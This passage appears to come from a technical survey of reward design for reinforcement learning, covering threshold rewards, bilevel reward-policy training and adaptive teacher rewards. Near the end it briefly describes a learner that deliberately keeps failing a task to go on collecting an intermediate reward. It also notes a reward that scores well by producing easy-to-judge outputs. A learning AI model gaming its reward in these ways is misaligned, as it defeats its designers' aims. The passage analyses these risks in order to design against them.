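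Bounding the reward limits the damage from a single large scoring error. Suppose the base model gives a garbled answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 12. The other answers are the left-leaning one (89.9%, scored 1) and the neutral one (10%, scored 2). With raw scores and β = 1, the model would give the garbled answer 98% of the time. With a threshold reward and B = 3, it would do so 0.7% of the time. Capping the scores at 3 would work about as well, so the protection comes from the bound, not the threshold.

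A threshold can make other errors worse because it exaggerates the reward model's preferences, including mistaken ones. If the reward model ranked the two political answers the wrong way round, raw scores would reduce the neutral answer from 10% to 3.9%, and the threshold reward would reduce it to 0.6%.

The paper tested two kinds of error. Adding random noise to the scores barely affected the threshold method, but such noise mostly averages out, unlike a consistent bias. In the other test, one reward model guided the answers and another scored them. The threshold method beat raw scores by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 in three such pairings. The paper attributes the small last gain to greater disagreement between the reward models, which ranked 40% of answer pairs differently, compared with 31% in the second pairing. However, the gains are hard to compare because the scores are on different scales.

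### Training the reward and the policy together

A reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of a system's outputs. Changing the reward changes the policy, and the new policy produces different outputs to compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, include this effect by treating training as a problem with two levels:

> choose ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)), where θ*(ν) maximises the expected total of the reward r_ν.

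Here ν stands for the parameters of the reward and θ for those of the policy. G measures how well the designer's aim is met, using behaviour that the policy θ* itself generates. To improve ν, the designer needs to know how the trained policy would respond:

> dθ*/dν = −(∂²V/∂ν∂θ) (∂²V/∂θ²)⁻¹,

where V is the policy's expected total reward. The last factor is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

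Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots that learned to walk, open a door and press a button. Programs with access to the true reward took the place of human judges. The algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, their G measures how well the reward model predicts the judges' choices. A reward can therefore score well by leading the policy to produce pairs that are easy to judge, whether or not the behaviour is good. A designer would need a separate measure of quality to rule this out.

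Later methods avoid the large matrix. They treat the policy as a free choice, but subtract a penalty for any amount by which it falls short of the best total achievable under the current reward. This requires only first derivatives. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses such a method. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, also update the reward and the policy side by side, instead of retraining the policy before each change of reward. Their comparison includes these results, where ε is the error allowed in the squared gradient:

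| Method | Second derivatives | Retrains the policy before each change of reward | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not derived |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | No | Yes | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, constant bonus for randomness | No | No | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking bonus | No | No | ε⁻¹⁰ |

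The bonus for randomness makes the policy respond smoothly to the reward, but it also changes the problem. Zeng and colleagues undo this change by shrinking the randomness bonus towards zero, but halving ε then takes about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 8 times when the randomness bonus is constant. In the limit, an agent indifferent between actions randomises among them instead of choosing the one the principal prefers. In the one-step running example, a bonus of exactly 1 would make the agent work only half the time, and the principal would earn 0.28 instead of 0.5.

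*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also avoids the large matrix, by using the exponential form that the best policy takes when there is a bonus for randomness. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the side-by-side approach to neural networks. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most analyses still do not cover agents that must obey constraints.

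The guarantees generally cover only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the reward bring no improvement. This point may be far from the best reward, as in the running example, where raising the bonus from zero in small steps only costs the principal money until the bonus reaches 1.

### Rewards that change as the agent learns

Two-level training is meant to find a reward that works once the policy has adapted to it. A designer can also change the reward while the agent learns, to suit what it has learned so far. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) does this in small steps during the agent's lifetime.

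*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* develops a version in which a teacher observes the learner's current policy, designs a reward that should improve that policy as much as possible, lets the learner train on it, and repeats the process. In one task, the learner has to pick up a key before it can collect the reward at its goal. A beginner benefits most from a reward for picking up the key, while a learner that already does so needs guidance to the goal. The teacher can also give different rewards to learners that start with different policies.

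The teacher must already know the best policy, so the method only works for tasks that somebody can already solve. In another version, the agent designs its own rewards from its experience and adds a bonus for exploring, so it needs no teacher.

Adapting the reward is safe only if the learner does not plan around the changes, as is also the case when a principal is still searching for the right bonus. A learner that planned around them could deliberately keep failing the rest of the task to keep getting the reward for finding the key.
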